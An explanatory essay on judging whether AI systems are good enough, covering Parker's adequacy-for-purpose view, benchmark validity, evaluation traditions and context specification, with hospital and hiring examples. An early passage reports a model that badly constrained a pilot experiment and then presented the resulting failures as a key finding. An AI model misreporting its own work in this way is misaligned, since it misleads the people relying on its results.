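# Judging whether an AI system is good enough: whose standards, and for which purposes

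## Why "good enough" needs a purpose and a standard

AI evaluation means measuring and predicting how an AI system behaves and affects society, so that people can decide how to use it. This definition is close to the one in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers in the field. Developers evaluate a system while they build it, companies before they buy it, and regulators when they need to check whether it breaks a rule. Many of these evaluations produce a score. A hospital and a games studio can rightly make opposite decisions based on the same score for the same system, because they want it for different purposes and would tolerate different failures.

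The research group Epoch AI published a clear case of this in November 2026. Its index combines many test results into one number per model. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, grading the results by hand against what Epoch expects of its staff. None of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met that standard.

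An earlier round of the test, in October, covered six models and eleven tasks, ranging from graphic design to research on AI data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the context that a new hire gets, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that earlier versions of the same two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led that round. On average, their output met 65% of the items on a rubric, a written list of the things Epoch would judge an employee's work on. Epoch would hand a task over to a model that met every item.

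The 65% of items a model meets may be the easy ones, so the score doesn't show that the model is two thirds of the way to good enough. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and capped the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who handed that in would have to redo it, however good the rest was.

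Whether an AI system is good enough depends on both the standard and the purpose. Hong found that in November two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so work that failed by one standard passed by another. Hong and colleagues also accept that a 65% output can help someone who is going to check and repair it, which is a different purpose from replacing that person. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart at the first try "most of the time", and Epoch now partly automates that step. Presumably that is reliable enough, despite the failures, because a bad chart is easy to spot and redo.

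Rankings depend on the purpose too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. They wanted to track progress where they expect the strongest models to matter most, so their 206 tasks include chip design and quantitative trading but not government or real estate. The ranking on Epoch's own index also changes when only software engineering is counted. For the previous pair of models, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, while Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Human graders apply a different standard in the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety discusses in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. They judge whether a paying client would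 accept the work as at least as good as a freelance professional's.

### The basic vocabulary

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares asking "is this a good model?" to asking "is this a good glass?" A parent who wants a glass that a toddler won't break will judge the same glass differently from someone who wants to impress the boss with a good wine.

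The parent, the toddler and the manufacturer are all *stakeholders*, a word that covers anyone who builds, buys, uses or oversees a thing, or is affected by it. The parent wants the glass to survive a fall and to fit a small hand, and each of these qualities is a *criterion*. To measure the first, the parent could drop twenty glasses of the same make from table height. The share that survives is a *metric*. If the parent will buy the glass only if at least nineteen of the twenty survive, nineteen is the *pass mark*. The criteria, their relative weights and the pass marks together make up the parent's *standard*, which is different from the technical standards that bodies such as ISO publish. The whole process, from choosing the test to reaching the verdict, is an *evaluation*. If a consumer magazine puts every glass on the market through the same drop test and publishes a ranking, it has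 made a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that results can be compared.

Now suppose the magazine drops its glasses on carpet. Nearly all survive and the count is correct, but a parent with a tiled kitchen learns almost nothing. The test lacks *construct validity*. A construct is the property a test is meant to measure, here resistance to breaking. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence for claims about that property. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can directly observe a trait such as personality.

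Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea of validity to benchmarks for large language models, and divide a benchmark into a construct, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school problems, but are less comfortable when people read the same scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Validity depends on what someone claims from a score, so the same test can be valid for a modest claim but weak for a more ambitious one. Bean and colleagues also discuss the AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's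 success on it would not predict how the model copes with large ones.

Construct validity is necessary for a sound judgement but not sufficient. Even with a perfect drop test on tiles, we would still have to decide whether nineteen out of twenty is enough, and the test would be no use to the person with the wine.

### The question in full

The missing parts fit into one sentence:

> Is system S, used by U in way W under circumstances B, adequate for purpose P, by the standard of G?

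The slots from S to P follow the philosopher of science Wendy Parker's account of when a scientific model is adequate for a purpose. G is the standard-setter, the person or body whose criteria, weights and pass marks apply. In Epoch's test, S is a model with its own workspace, U is an Epoch manager with a task to delegate, W is a single attempt without help, B is the context a new hire gets, P is finished work, and G is Epoch. No model was good enough on any task in that test. Whether the outputs would be good enough if W were "as a first draft that an employee corrects" is still unknown, because nobody graded them for that use.

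A court that asks whether speech-to-text software is accurate might want to know whether it is adequate, by the presiding judge's standard, for producing an official transcript within a day, when each speaker has a microphone and clerks correct the software's drafts against the recording. The court couldn't tell from the fact that 95% of words are correct, because it matters a great deal whether the other 5% are "um" or "not".

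The question "Is it safe?" leaves even more unstated. A school could be asking whether a chatbot is adequate for explaining homework to pupils aged thirteen to fifteen without ever encouraging self-harm. The pupils would use it alone, sometimes late at night, and the standard would be that of the staff member responsible for child protection. A security agency asking the same question about the same model may want to know whether a skilled attacker could get help with a weapon. Because the users and harms differ, a clean result on one test is hardly any evidence about the other.

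"Is it as good as a doctor?" is hard to answer, first because it is unclear which doctor is meant. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim asks of any "human level" score whether the humans were experts or undergraduates, and whether they had enough time. Suppose adults at home use a symptom checker when the local clinic is closed, describing their complaint in their own words. A usable question would be whether it is adequate for deciding between going to hospital that night and waiting until morning, by the standard of the emergency physicians who would see them. Human performance may still supply the pass mark, but the evaluator has to specify which humans and give them the same task.

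### How often evaluators leave the slots empty

None of the large surveys of evaluation practice counts how many evaluators name a user, a purpose and a standard-setter, but they do count things similar enough to be informative.

The oldest paper, by Hutchinson and colleagues, is from 2022, before most of today's language-model benchmarks. They read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, 195 of which evaluated a model. In 175 of these, the researchers tested on data from the same source as the training data, although the data a system handles in real use rarely comes from that source. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. Hutchinson and colleagues' explanation is that most of the researchers wanted to know whether one learning method beats another, which they call a "learner-centric" question.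 Someone deciding whether to deploy a model has an "application-centric" question instead.

They also work out how much a person has to assume in order to get from the second question to a plain accuracy figure. The starting point is the wish to understand a model together with its "ecosystem", the people and machinery around it. The first assumption is that only consequences count, so that it no longer matters how the developers got their data. The second is that the surroundings reduce to inputs *x* and correct answers *y*. The third is that once the model has produced its prediction *ŷ*, the input can be forgotten, and with it the difference between missing a pedestrian on the pavement and missing one who is crossing the road. The fourth is that each outcome has a value in numbers which can be averaged over people. The fifth is that all errors are equally bad:

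$$\text{Utility}(\hat{y}, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{average utility} = P(\hat{y} = y)$$

That probability is accuracy. The sixth assumption is that accuracy on the test data equals accuracy in use. The second assumption removes U, W and B from the template, and the fifth fills in G without consulting anyone, since "all errors count the same" is itself a standard, which few users of a medical or driving system would accept.

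Bean and colleagues reviewed later work, using 29 experts to assess 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Authors defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of cases. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, so roughly four benchmarks in ten had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. "Harmlessness" has no neutral definition, so it helps to know whose is in use. The other figures are harder to excuse. Authors gave evidence of construct validity for 53.4% of the benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, about the same share as in the earlier survey (31 of 195 papers), though the two teams counted slightly different things. The percentages are rough because agreement between reviewers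 who read the same paper was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and because the sample misses benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) used a language model to sort 14,767 papers that introduced or updated an evaluation resource between January 2022 and August 2026. The number of such papers rose from 160 in all of 2022 to 5,734 in the first eight months of 2026. More of them now aim at particular professions. Between January–August 2024 and the same months of 2026, papers on healthcare rose from 174 to 736 and papers on finance and business from 102 to 667. This should make users and purposes easier to name, but Wang's seven coded fields, which include domain, language and source of the test material, don't record either, so the data can't show whether the papers named them.

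One field does relate to the standard, because it records who or what gives the score. Over the same period, the share of papers in which a language model acts as judge rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, and the share with human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. Wang did not measure how often the sorting model mislabelled a paper. If 5% of the labels were wrong each year, those errors could account for the fall in human judging but not for the rise in model judging.

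A model that grades by a nurse's rubric applies the nurse's standard, more or less faithfully. But if the instructions lack detail, the model falls back on its own preferences, and there is reason to distrust those preferences. Wang cites experiments in which model judges favoured systems trained on material from related models, and Hong found that the models in Epoch's test preferred their own output to better human work.

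### Evaluators who want different things

Professional evaluators sometimes don't state what a result is for because they and their usual readers already know. This causes problems when the result reaches other readers. Burden and colleagues sorted the papers they reviewed into six traditions, each with its own aims and habits.

| Tradition | What its evaluators are after | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
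| Benchmarking | Comparing systems on the same tasks | 57% |
| Exploratory | Testing a hypothesis about why a system behaves as it does | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Measuring an underlying ability that explains the scores | 12% |
| "Evals" | Finding unsafe behaviour, often by trying to provoke it | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Guaranteeing a minimum of safety or reliability | 7.9% |
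| Real-world impact | Measuring what changes when people use the system | 3.2% |

A few papers belong to two traditions, and Burden and colleagues picked their sample for variety, so the shares are only a loose guide to the field. Still, only four papers belong to the real-world impact tradition, which is the closest to the question a buyer or a patient would ask. Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and developers have often released a newer model by the time the results are in.

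Evaluations differ in whom they serve as well as in their methods. Researchers mostly want to understand systems, deployers want to know whether a product is fit to sell, and regulators want assurance about risks and legal compliance. These groups may use the same term for different things. Developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to find out whether a system is safe to release, while a company considering adopting the system uses the phrase to mean checking whether it can take over certain tasks. Burden and colleagues point out that "evaluation" refers to measuring capabilities in one article of the EU's AI Act and to identifying risks in another. Applying a result from one setting to another can therefore lead to serious mistakes. For example, a team's failure to provoke unsafe behaviour does not guarantee that the system is safe.

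Manheim thinks some of these differences will never go away. Developers train their models towards the tests they use for development, so those tests can't also serve as independent proof that the models work. Auditors may have to keep their tests secret to stop developers from cheating, and then the public can't inspect them. Manheim concludes that even bad evaluations give some information, especially to people who understand what was evaluated, and that policymakers who ignore them usually end up with no evidence at all.

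## What it means for a system to be adequate for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defends the *adequacy-for-purpose view*, on which evaluators should find out whether a model will do a particular job. Another approach is to ask how accurately and completely the model represents the world, with a perfect copy as the ideal. Scientists who model storms, rivers or the climate can't judge a model by whether it is true, because they know their models are partly false, having left some things out and simplified others on purpose.

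One reason to judge a model by its adequacy for a purpose is to avoid misplaced trust. When a model's results match some observations, scientists may announce that they have "confirmed the model". Users then trust its other results, even though the match may not support them. The same thing happens with language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

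Parker intends the view to cover tools other than scientific models, including larger systems that contain a model. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) has since applied it to machine learning.

### Parker's definitions

For Parker, a purpose is a goal. The goal may be to learn something, such as whether a river will flood, or to achieve a practical result, such as keeping a town dry. It can also include a condition on how the user reaches it, such as predicting the flood for roughly the right reasons. People often state purposes loosely, so the evaluator first has to work out what would count as success.

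A tool is *adequate in an instance* if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Parker's example is a climate scientist who uses a model to find out whether rising greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950. If the scientist correctly concludes that they did, the model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other climate variables.

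A tool is *adequate in a context of use* if people who use it in that type of situation are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker puts this in words, but it is easy to write as a formula, with M for the tool, P for the purpose, C for the context and θ for the probability that counts as "very likely":

$$M \text{ is adequate for } P \text{ in } C \iff \Pr(\text{user achieves } P \mid \text{user works with } M \text{ in } C) \ge \theta$$

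Parker doesn't decide whether this probability is a long-run frequency or a built-in tendency. Either way, it concerns what would happen if people used the system, so a system can be adequate before anyone deploys it. One example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. Its users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set method, with the power on and a climate like today's. The model is adequate if they are very likely to predict correctly whether the sea will pass a dangerous level at certain places on the coast within 48 hours.

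A buyer needs an AI product to be adequate in a context, but a vendor's demonstration usually shows only that it was adequate in an instance. Parker also mentions a much weaker notion of adequacy, that someone could at least sometimes achieve the purpose by using the tool in some way. A demonstration that took the vendor thirty attempts would show little more than that.

Adequacy is all or nothing, but many purposes can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent, so Parker adds a graded notion, *fitness for purpose*. The evaluator ranks possible achievements from the minimally acceptable to the most desired. The higher the achievement a tool is adequate for, the fitter it is. For example, if the purpose is to teach geography to high-school students in Illinois, even a small gain in knowledge counts as success, but if one teaching model almost always produces a larger gain than another, it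 is the fitter of the two.

Because this definition depends on what a tool almost always achieves, it can rank systems differently than their average scores do. Suppose one system writes a superb report nine times out of ten and a useless one the tenth time, while another nearly always writes a report that is just acceptable. The first may well have the higher average score. But if "very likely" means 99%, the first isn't adequate even for writing acceptable reports, so the second is fitter for the purpose.

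Parker's main claim is that a model's adequacy depends on more than its relation to the world. An adequate model has to suit five things at once: the target T, which is the part of the world it represents, the user U, the way of using it W, the background circumstances B and the purpose P. Parker compares these to the dimensions of a problem to which the model has to be a solution, and there may be several solutions. To find out whether a drug relieves a symptom, one scientist might use mice and another a simulation of the drug's chemistry, and both models could be adequate despite having almost nothing in common.

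### One model, several verdicts

In a hypothetical hospital, a language model drafts the letter sent to a patient's family doctor when the patient goes home. The target is the patient's stay in hospital. The user is a junior doctor who has treated the patient all week and who checks each draft against the drug chart, corrects it and signs it. The circumstances are an ordinary weekday on a ward with complete electronic records. The purpose is to get the family doctor a letter by the next day with no mistakes in the medicines, and the hospital has decided that "very likely" means 99% of letters.

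Assume that every letter arrives on time. If a share *e* of the drafts contain a mistake in the medicines, and the doctor catches a share *c* of those drafts, then the share of letters that go out wrong is

$$e(1-c) = 0.10 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.005$$

when one draft in ten is wrong and the doctor catches 95% of the bad ones. So 99.5% of letters are right, and the model is adequate.

The same model can become inadequate when only the user changes. A temporary doctor who started that morning follows the same steps but has never met the patient. If the chart still lists a drug that a consultant stopped on the ward round, and the draft repeats the error, the temporary doctor has no reason to object. If this doctor catches 60% of the bad drafts, 4% of letters go out wrong, and the model is inadequate.

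Suppose the doctor who knows the patient returns and only the workflow changes. The hospital now asks the doctor to sign all the letters in one batch at the end of the shift, relying on memory instead of the chart. If the doctor catches 70% of the bad drafts, 3% of letters go out wrong. The circumstances matter too. On a ward that keeps part of the drug chart on paper, where the model can't read it, more drafts will be wrong to begin with.

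| What differs from the first case | Drafts with a mistake | Bad drafts caught | Letters that are right | Adequate at 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 95% | 99.5% | Yes |
| User: a temporary doctor | 10% | 60% | 96% | No |
| Workflow: batch signing from memory | 10% | 70% | 97% | No |
| Circumstances: partly paper records | 30% | 95% | 98.5% | No |

The purpose could also change. If the hospital mainly wanted to save doctors' time, batch signing might be the only arrangement in the table where the model is adequate.

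The dimensions also interact. Parker points out that how a model should represent its target can depend on who is using it and how. Imagine a second model that makes mistakes in 15% of its drafts but marks every medicine on which the hospital's records disagree. The temporary doctor phones the ward about the marked medicines and catches 95% of the bad drafts. Only 0.75% of letters then go out wrong, so the less accurate model is adequate for this user and the more accurate one isn't. One of Parker's own examples is a mathematical model whose equations are very accurate but too complex for its users to find the explanation in them. Another is a computer model with a simplification that magnifies the usual errors in its starting data. Scientists might use the same model successfully if they had a better way of estimating that data.

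### Gathering evidence

Evaluators can learn something from how a system is built before they run it. Parker gives the example of a climate model whose ocean has no internal movement. An evaluator can reject it immediately for studying how ocean dynamics will change, because it can't give any insight into that. The same applies to a letter-drafting model with no access to the drug chart. Evidence that a system is well built is usually less conclusive. If a species of mouse shares the relevant biochemistry with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory, this supports using it to test a drug, but the test could still mislead.

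Evaluators can also test the parts of a system separately. Engineers sometimes set limits in advance, such as requiring one component's results to stay within 5% of the observed values. However, a large error in one part does no harm if another part reliably cancels it. Speech-recognition software that misspells drug names may be acceptable in a hospital where a later component matches every name against a list of approved drugs. Evaluators therefore can't always judge the whole system from separate tests of its parts.

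A direct test checks a sample of real uses in the context of interest. In the hospital, a pharmacist could check signed letters picked at random. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the sample and on whether its cases are typical in difficulty. If the hospital wants to be 95% confident that at least 99% of letters are right, a run of 299 letters without a mistake would be enough, because a system that fails once in a hundred letters would produce such a run only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). But the arrangement in the first row of the table, which is adequate, would produce such a run only about 22% of the time. To recognise it reliably, the hospital would have to check many more letters and allow for a few mistakes.

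Some direct tests are impossible or reckless, such as waiting for a leak at a nuclear reactor to find out whether a model correctly predicts where the radioactive material will go. Evaluators can instead test the model indirectly, by checking how well it simulates the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will predict a leak at the reactor correctly.

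Benchmarks are only indirect tests for most of the purposes people choose an AI system for. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high benchmark score is meaningful only if there is reason to think it is a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks, and that there rarely is. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites work by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which methods for explaining a model's predictions to its users looked helpful in simplified evaluations but failed when the researchers tested them in the setting of a real application.

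Parker's account explains why a model's success in one setting is a poor guide to its success in another. Adequacy depends on the model and on its users, their methods and their circumstances, so a change in any of these can make the model inadequate. A weather model may forecast well for one team and worse for another that feeds it a narrower range of starting data. By contrast, if a model represents a river accurately, its results should fit good observations of the river whoever makes the comparison.

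A system can also succeed in more than one way. In one hospital the letters may be right because the drafts are nearly perfect, and in another because an excellent pharmacist corrects them. An audit of signed letters would give both hospitals the same result. A model that writes good drafts would probably also do so at a third hospital with similar records, but that hospital would not have the same pharmacist. To predict the results there, an evaluator has to count the mistakes both before and after the check.

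In practice, evaluators combine several kinds of evidence. Parker describes how Haasnoot and colleagues assessed a computer model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. The team could not test the model directly, because it covered several possible future climates, at most one of which will happen. They checked that the model included the relevant processes and ran fast enough for a five-year planning programme. They also checked whether one component correctly showed when past lake levels had passed the threshold for serious damage, and whether experts and stakeholders found the model's responses to changes, such as altered dikes, plausible. All the results were favourable, and the team concluded that the model was adequate. Parker notes that they never explained why these checks together were enough. An AI evaluation that lists a dozen favourable results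 and then recommends deployment can easily omit the same explanation.

### Objections and replies

The view may be too demanding to be useful, because evaluators have to consider the target, user, method, circumstances and goal together, and will often fail to reach a verdict. Katzav argued in 2014 that climate models present this problem, since nobody can show that they predict long-term changes to within a given margin of error. Katzav proposed asking instead whether a model's results are "real possibilities", roughly, things we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to assess. Evaluators who can't settle their original question can look for a related, less ambitious purpose that still interests them.

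This is a good defence of the theory and fairly good practical advice. A hospital that can't show that unchecked letters are safe might be able to show that the model is adequate for listing medicines for a doctor to verify. But the hospital wanted finished letters, and busy staff may treat the list as finished too, which would leave the evaluator with evidence for a use that rarely happens.

Other critics might find the view too narrow, because scientists sometimes want only an accurate picture of something, with no further use in mind. Parker answers that accurate representation can itself be a purpose. Evaluators may also study a model's accuracy first and work out later what the model is good for, which is roughly what happens with AI systems that have no single purpose. Parker's reply makes the view hard to refute, since almost any aim now counts as a purpose. But the view still has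 content, because anyone who wants an accurate picture has to say in which respects it should be accurate and how accurate is enough.

Parker argues that judging the model inadequate in the hospital example covers only that context, and that the model may be adequate in many others. This answers the objection that it seems unfair to call the model inadequate when the temporary doctor misses mistakes that a colleague would have caught. People often need to know whether a tool works in the conditions they have, even when their methods are imperfect and they can't yet improve them. The judgment also doesn't imply that somebody should fix the model, since having a doctor who knows the patient sign the letter might be cheaper and work better.

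Parker distinguishes between *adequacy in practice*, which concerns the conditions in which people actually use a tool, and *adequacy in principle*, which concerns ideal conditions with competent and conscientious users. A vendor who says that the doctor should have noticed the mistake is appealing to adequacy in principle. Even if the vendor is right, the hospital may be right not to buy the product. Responsibility for a letter that harms a patient is a separate question, which depends on what each side promised and could have foreseen.

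The last objection is that the view undervalues accuracy by treating it as no more important than convenience. As computers get faster, the critic says, practical limits will fade and only accuracy will matter. Parker agrees that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but expects some practical limits to last, including the limits of human understanding. Inaccuracy can also be harmless. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker 2021) gives the example of a scientist investigating whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, who needs to know whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. A dating method that puts both events several million years too early would still give the right answer, as long as it is precise and makes the same error for both.

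The objection has more force for AI systems than this reply suggests, as the formula for the letters shows. If fewer than 1% of drafts contain a mistake, at least 99% of letters will be right no matter who checks them, or even if nobody does, as long as the checkers don't add mistakes. So an accurate model is adequate in more contexts and more likely to stay adequate when the staff or the workflow changes. Parker would presumably accept this. A buyer who can't predict how people will use a system therefore has a good reason to pay for more accuracy than the planned use requires.

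### When the makers of data are not its users

Bokulich and Parker extend the view from models to data, which people tend to treat as a direct record of the world. Suppose a meteorologist adds up a year of readings from a rain gauge that collects too little when it is windy, and the total is within 8% of the true rainfall. The readings are adequate for estimating rainfall to within 10%, but not to within 5%.

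But if the meteorologist also has good records of wind speed and a reliable equation for the loss, they may be able to correct the readings and reach 5%. Bokulich and Parker call such data *adequate given resources*, meaning that the user has the information, skills and equipment to use it in some coherent way that achieves the purpose. Data can even serve purposes that its collectors never considered. The Mars rover Curiosity carried motion sensors for navigation, and geologists later used the sensors' readings to estimate changes in gravity, and from those the density of the rock below.

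Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose may no longer be a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data aren't the people who use it. Wallis supports this with a case from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational analysis of data about communities of microbes, and also proposes distinguishing three meanings of "data model".

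Benchmark scores are data too, and the people who produce them often don't know the people who use them. A university group may write the questions, a developer may run the test and publish the score, and a hospital may read it two years later. The group can't judge whether the scores are adequate for the hospital's purpose because it doesn't know about the hospital. It may also have written the questions only to compare learning methods, an aim Hutchinson and colleagues call learner-centric. The hospital knows its own purpose but may not know how the group chose the questions or how the developer ran the test.

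So a version of Wallis's challenge applies to benchmark scores, and it is a strong reason not to call a benchmark "good" or "validated" without saying for what purpose. It is less of a problem for the hospital, which can still ask what it could do with the scores given its resources. How much it can do depends on what the benchmark's makers and the developer have published.

Suppose a medical benchmark has 800 general questions and 200 about medicines. Model A answers 720 of the general questions and 80 of the others correctly, a total of 80%. Model B answers 608 and 172 correctly, a total of 78%. A hospital that sees only the totals will prefer A. If it has the separate results, it can see that B scores 86% on medicines and A only 40%, and shortlist B for its own trial. The scores may be adequate for that modest purpose, even though they can't show that B's letters would be safe.

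The separate results serve the same purpose here as the wind records do for the rain gauge. Bokulich and Parker recommend that data come with a record of its original purpose and later changes, because the purpose suggests which errors the collectors tried to avoid and which they probably let through. For a benchmark, this record would include what the questions were meant to distinguish, how their writers selected them and what they have since removed. Some separation will remain wherever testers have to keep their questions secret.

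### Fairness

Grote (2024), in *Fairness as adequacy*, connects adequacy with fairness in a "sociotechnical" view of evaluating machine-learning models, which considers a system together with the people and institutions around it. Researchers often measure fairness by comparing a model's error rates for different groups of people. Parker's dimensions are one way to see what such a comparison can miss.

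Suppose that 10% of the hospital's drafts contain a mistake, both for patients who share a language with the staff and for those who don't. Doctors catch some mistakes by going over the medicines with the patient, which is harder without a shared language. If they catch 95% of the bad drafts for the first group and 80% for the second, 0.5% of the first group's letters and 2% of the second group's will be wrong. If at least 99% of letters must be correct, the system is adequate for the first group but not for the second, even though the drafts are equally good. Extra checks can also make the system adequate for a group whose drafts are worse.

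An evaluator can deal with this by writing fairness into the purpose, since Parker allows purposes to include conditions. The purpose would then be a correct letter for patients in each group, so a system that failed one group would have performed badly even if its average over all patients was good. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes a different perspective as the most common in machine learning, on which any value may shape decisions as long as it doesn't reduce the model's performance.

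It also changes how we understand a conflict between fairness and accuracy. Researchers have described formal trade-offs in which making a model fairer, by some mathematical definition, makes its predictions less accurate. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour 2024) argues against the common assumption that these trade-offs directly imply a conflict between the underlying values. The letters show how the trade-off can exist without that conflict. The hospital could hire interpreters so that doctors catch as many mistakes for one group as for the other. Fewer wrong letters would go out and the gap would close, without changing the model's accuracy.

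### Who decides what counts as "very likely"

Parker's account still needs somebody to set θ, the probability that counts as "very likely", and P_min, the least that counts as success. Parker notes that the necessary probability can vary, depending for example on how important the purpose is, but doesn't say who judges the importance. Bokulich and Parker describe P_min as whatever "the evaluator considers minimally-acceptable". That leaves the decision to whoever carries out the evaluation, who may work for the vendor.

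*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* treats adequacy as a political matter. A model is good if deploying it has the desired effects, but people can disagree about whose desires count and what to compare the effects with. The paper makes stakeholders responsible for choosing the objective, and uses an organisation's current practice as the baseline rather than a hypothetical best result.

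Even with a baseline, stakeholders can disagree. Suppose doctors at the hospital get the medicines wrong in 2% of the letters they write without the model, and in 0.5% with the model and a careful check. The hospital's manager sees a quarter as many mistakes and wants to go ahead. A family doctor who receives 400 of these letters a year can expect two to be wrong, without knowing which two, and may want 99.9% of letters to be right before relying on them. Knowing how much harm a wrong letter does would help to set the required accuracy, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh that harm against the doctors' time. The manager and the family doctor agree about the user, the workflow, the circumstances, the purpose and every measurement. Parker's definition works equally well with 99% or 99.9%, so the hospital can't use it to choose between them.

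## Writing down the purpose and the context of use

Organisations often choose a test for an AI system before they have written down who will use the system, how, and for what. Those without evaluation staff tend to use whatever tests are available. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) point out that such tests rarely address the questions these organisations care about most. They propose a procedure called *context specification*, to be done before choosing a test.

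### From a worry to something observable

A team first identifies who will decide about the system, use it, oversee it or be affected by it. It also needs to know what the system is for and how people are likely to use it, including in ways the seller didn't plan. The team notes the organisation's constraints and habits, and collects its documents and logs and any rules that apply.

The team then does three things with this material. In *elicitation*, it finds out what people hope for and worry about, through interviews, workshops, surveys and reading. In *systematisation*, it groups these concerns, drops some, and turns the rest into constructs, each defined clearly enough that different people understand it the same way. In *preliminary operationalisation*, it connects each construct to things an evaluator could observe. A language model can help by summarising policies and suggesting topics.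 But staff rarely write down their workarounds, or what they skip when busy, so the team also has to talk to them.

The most useful idea in the procedure is probably the *linking mechanism*, a description of how the system's behaviour, combined with the way people use it, could lead to an outcome someone cares about. For example, software that ranks job applicants also determines whose application a tired recruiter reads first. An evaluator who has written this down knows that testing the software alone won't be enough, because the effect depends on the recruiter. Testing the software alone would be enough if the worry were that it ranks the same application differently on different days.

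The result is a *context brief*. It records the people involved, the likely uses, the constraints, the decisions that depend on the evaluation, the linking mechanisms, and what the team still doesn't know. It also maps each concern to a construct, and each construct to one or more *indicators*, which are observable signs of it. Holmes and colleagues use the indicators, which aren't final metrics, to make clear what a metric would have to capture, before anyone picks one because it is easy to compute.

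### The rail operator's hiring tool

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a publicly owned rail operator that has 1,000 employees. It wants to use AI to help hire rail operations controllers, a safety-critical job, across twenty regions. The tool comes from an outside vendor, ranks applicants before interviews, and includes a chatbot that recruiters can ask about each applicant.

The operator wants to know whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, whether employees rely on it too much and lose important skills, whether it shifts liability to frontline workers, and who benefits while others take on new risks. Holmes and colleagues map these four concerns to the constructs of productivity, over-reliance, accountability, and fairness and equity.

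The sample brief doesn't include an indicator for each construct, but it has enough detail to work one out for over-reliance. Recruiters can accept a ranking, override it or pass it to someone else. They have many applications and little time, and they are starting to trust the top-ranked applicants by default. The brief gives two linking mechanisms: recruiters under time pressure may defer to the ranking, and the chatbot's summary may settle their view of an applicant before they read the application. The things to find out include how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the summary or the application first, and whether anyone records the overrides.

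The override rate can be observed but is hard to interpret alone. Suppose experienced controllers read 200 applications without seeing the ranking and judge that the tool badly misplaced 30 of them. The recruiters overrode 10 rankings, including 6 of those 30. In another region, the tool misplaced only 6 of 200 applications, and the recruiters overrode exactly those 6.

| | First region | Second region |
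|---|---|---|
| Rankings that recruiters overrode | 10 of 200 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Bad rankings that recruiters overrode | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The first region has a problem with over-reliance, even though its override rate is higher than the second region's. The share of bad rankings that recruiters correct is therefore a better indicator. To test whether the summaries contribute to over-reliance, the operator could decide at random whether a recruiter sees the summary or the application first, and compare the shares corrected in each case.

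If the operator works this out early and finds that the tool doesn't record overrides, it can ask the vendor to add a log before signing the contract. The operator can also see that the original concern combined two concerns, over-reliance and loss of skill. Correcting few bad rankings is a sign that recruiters rely too much on the tool today, but it doesn't show that they are losing skills. To find that out, the operator would have to ask the same recruiters to rank a batch of applications without the tool now, and a similar batch in a year.

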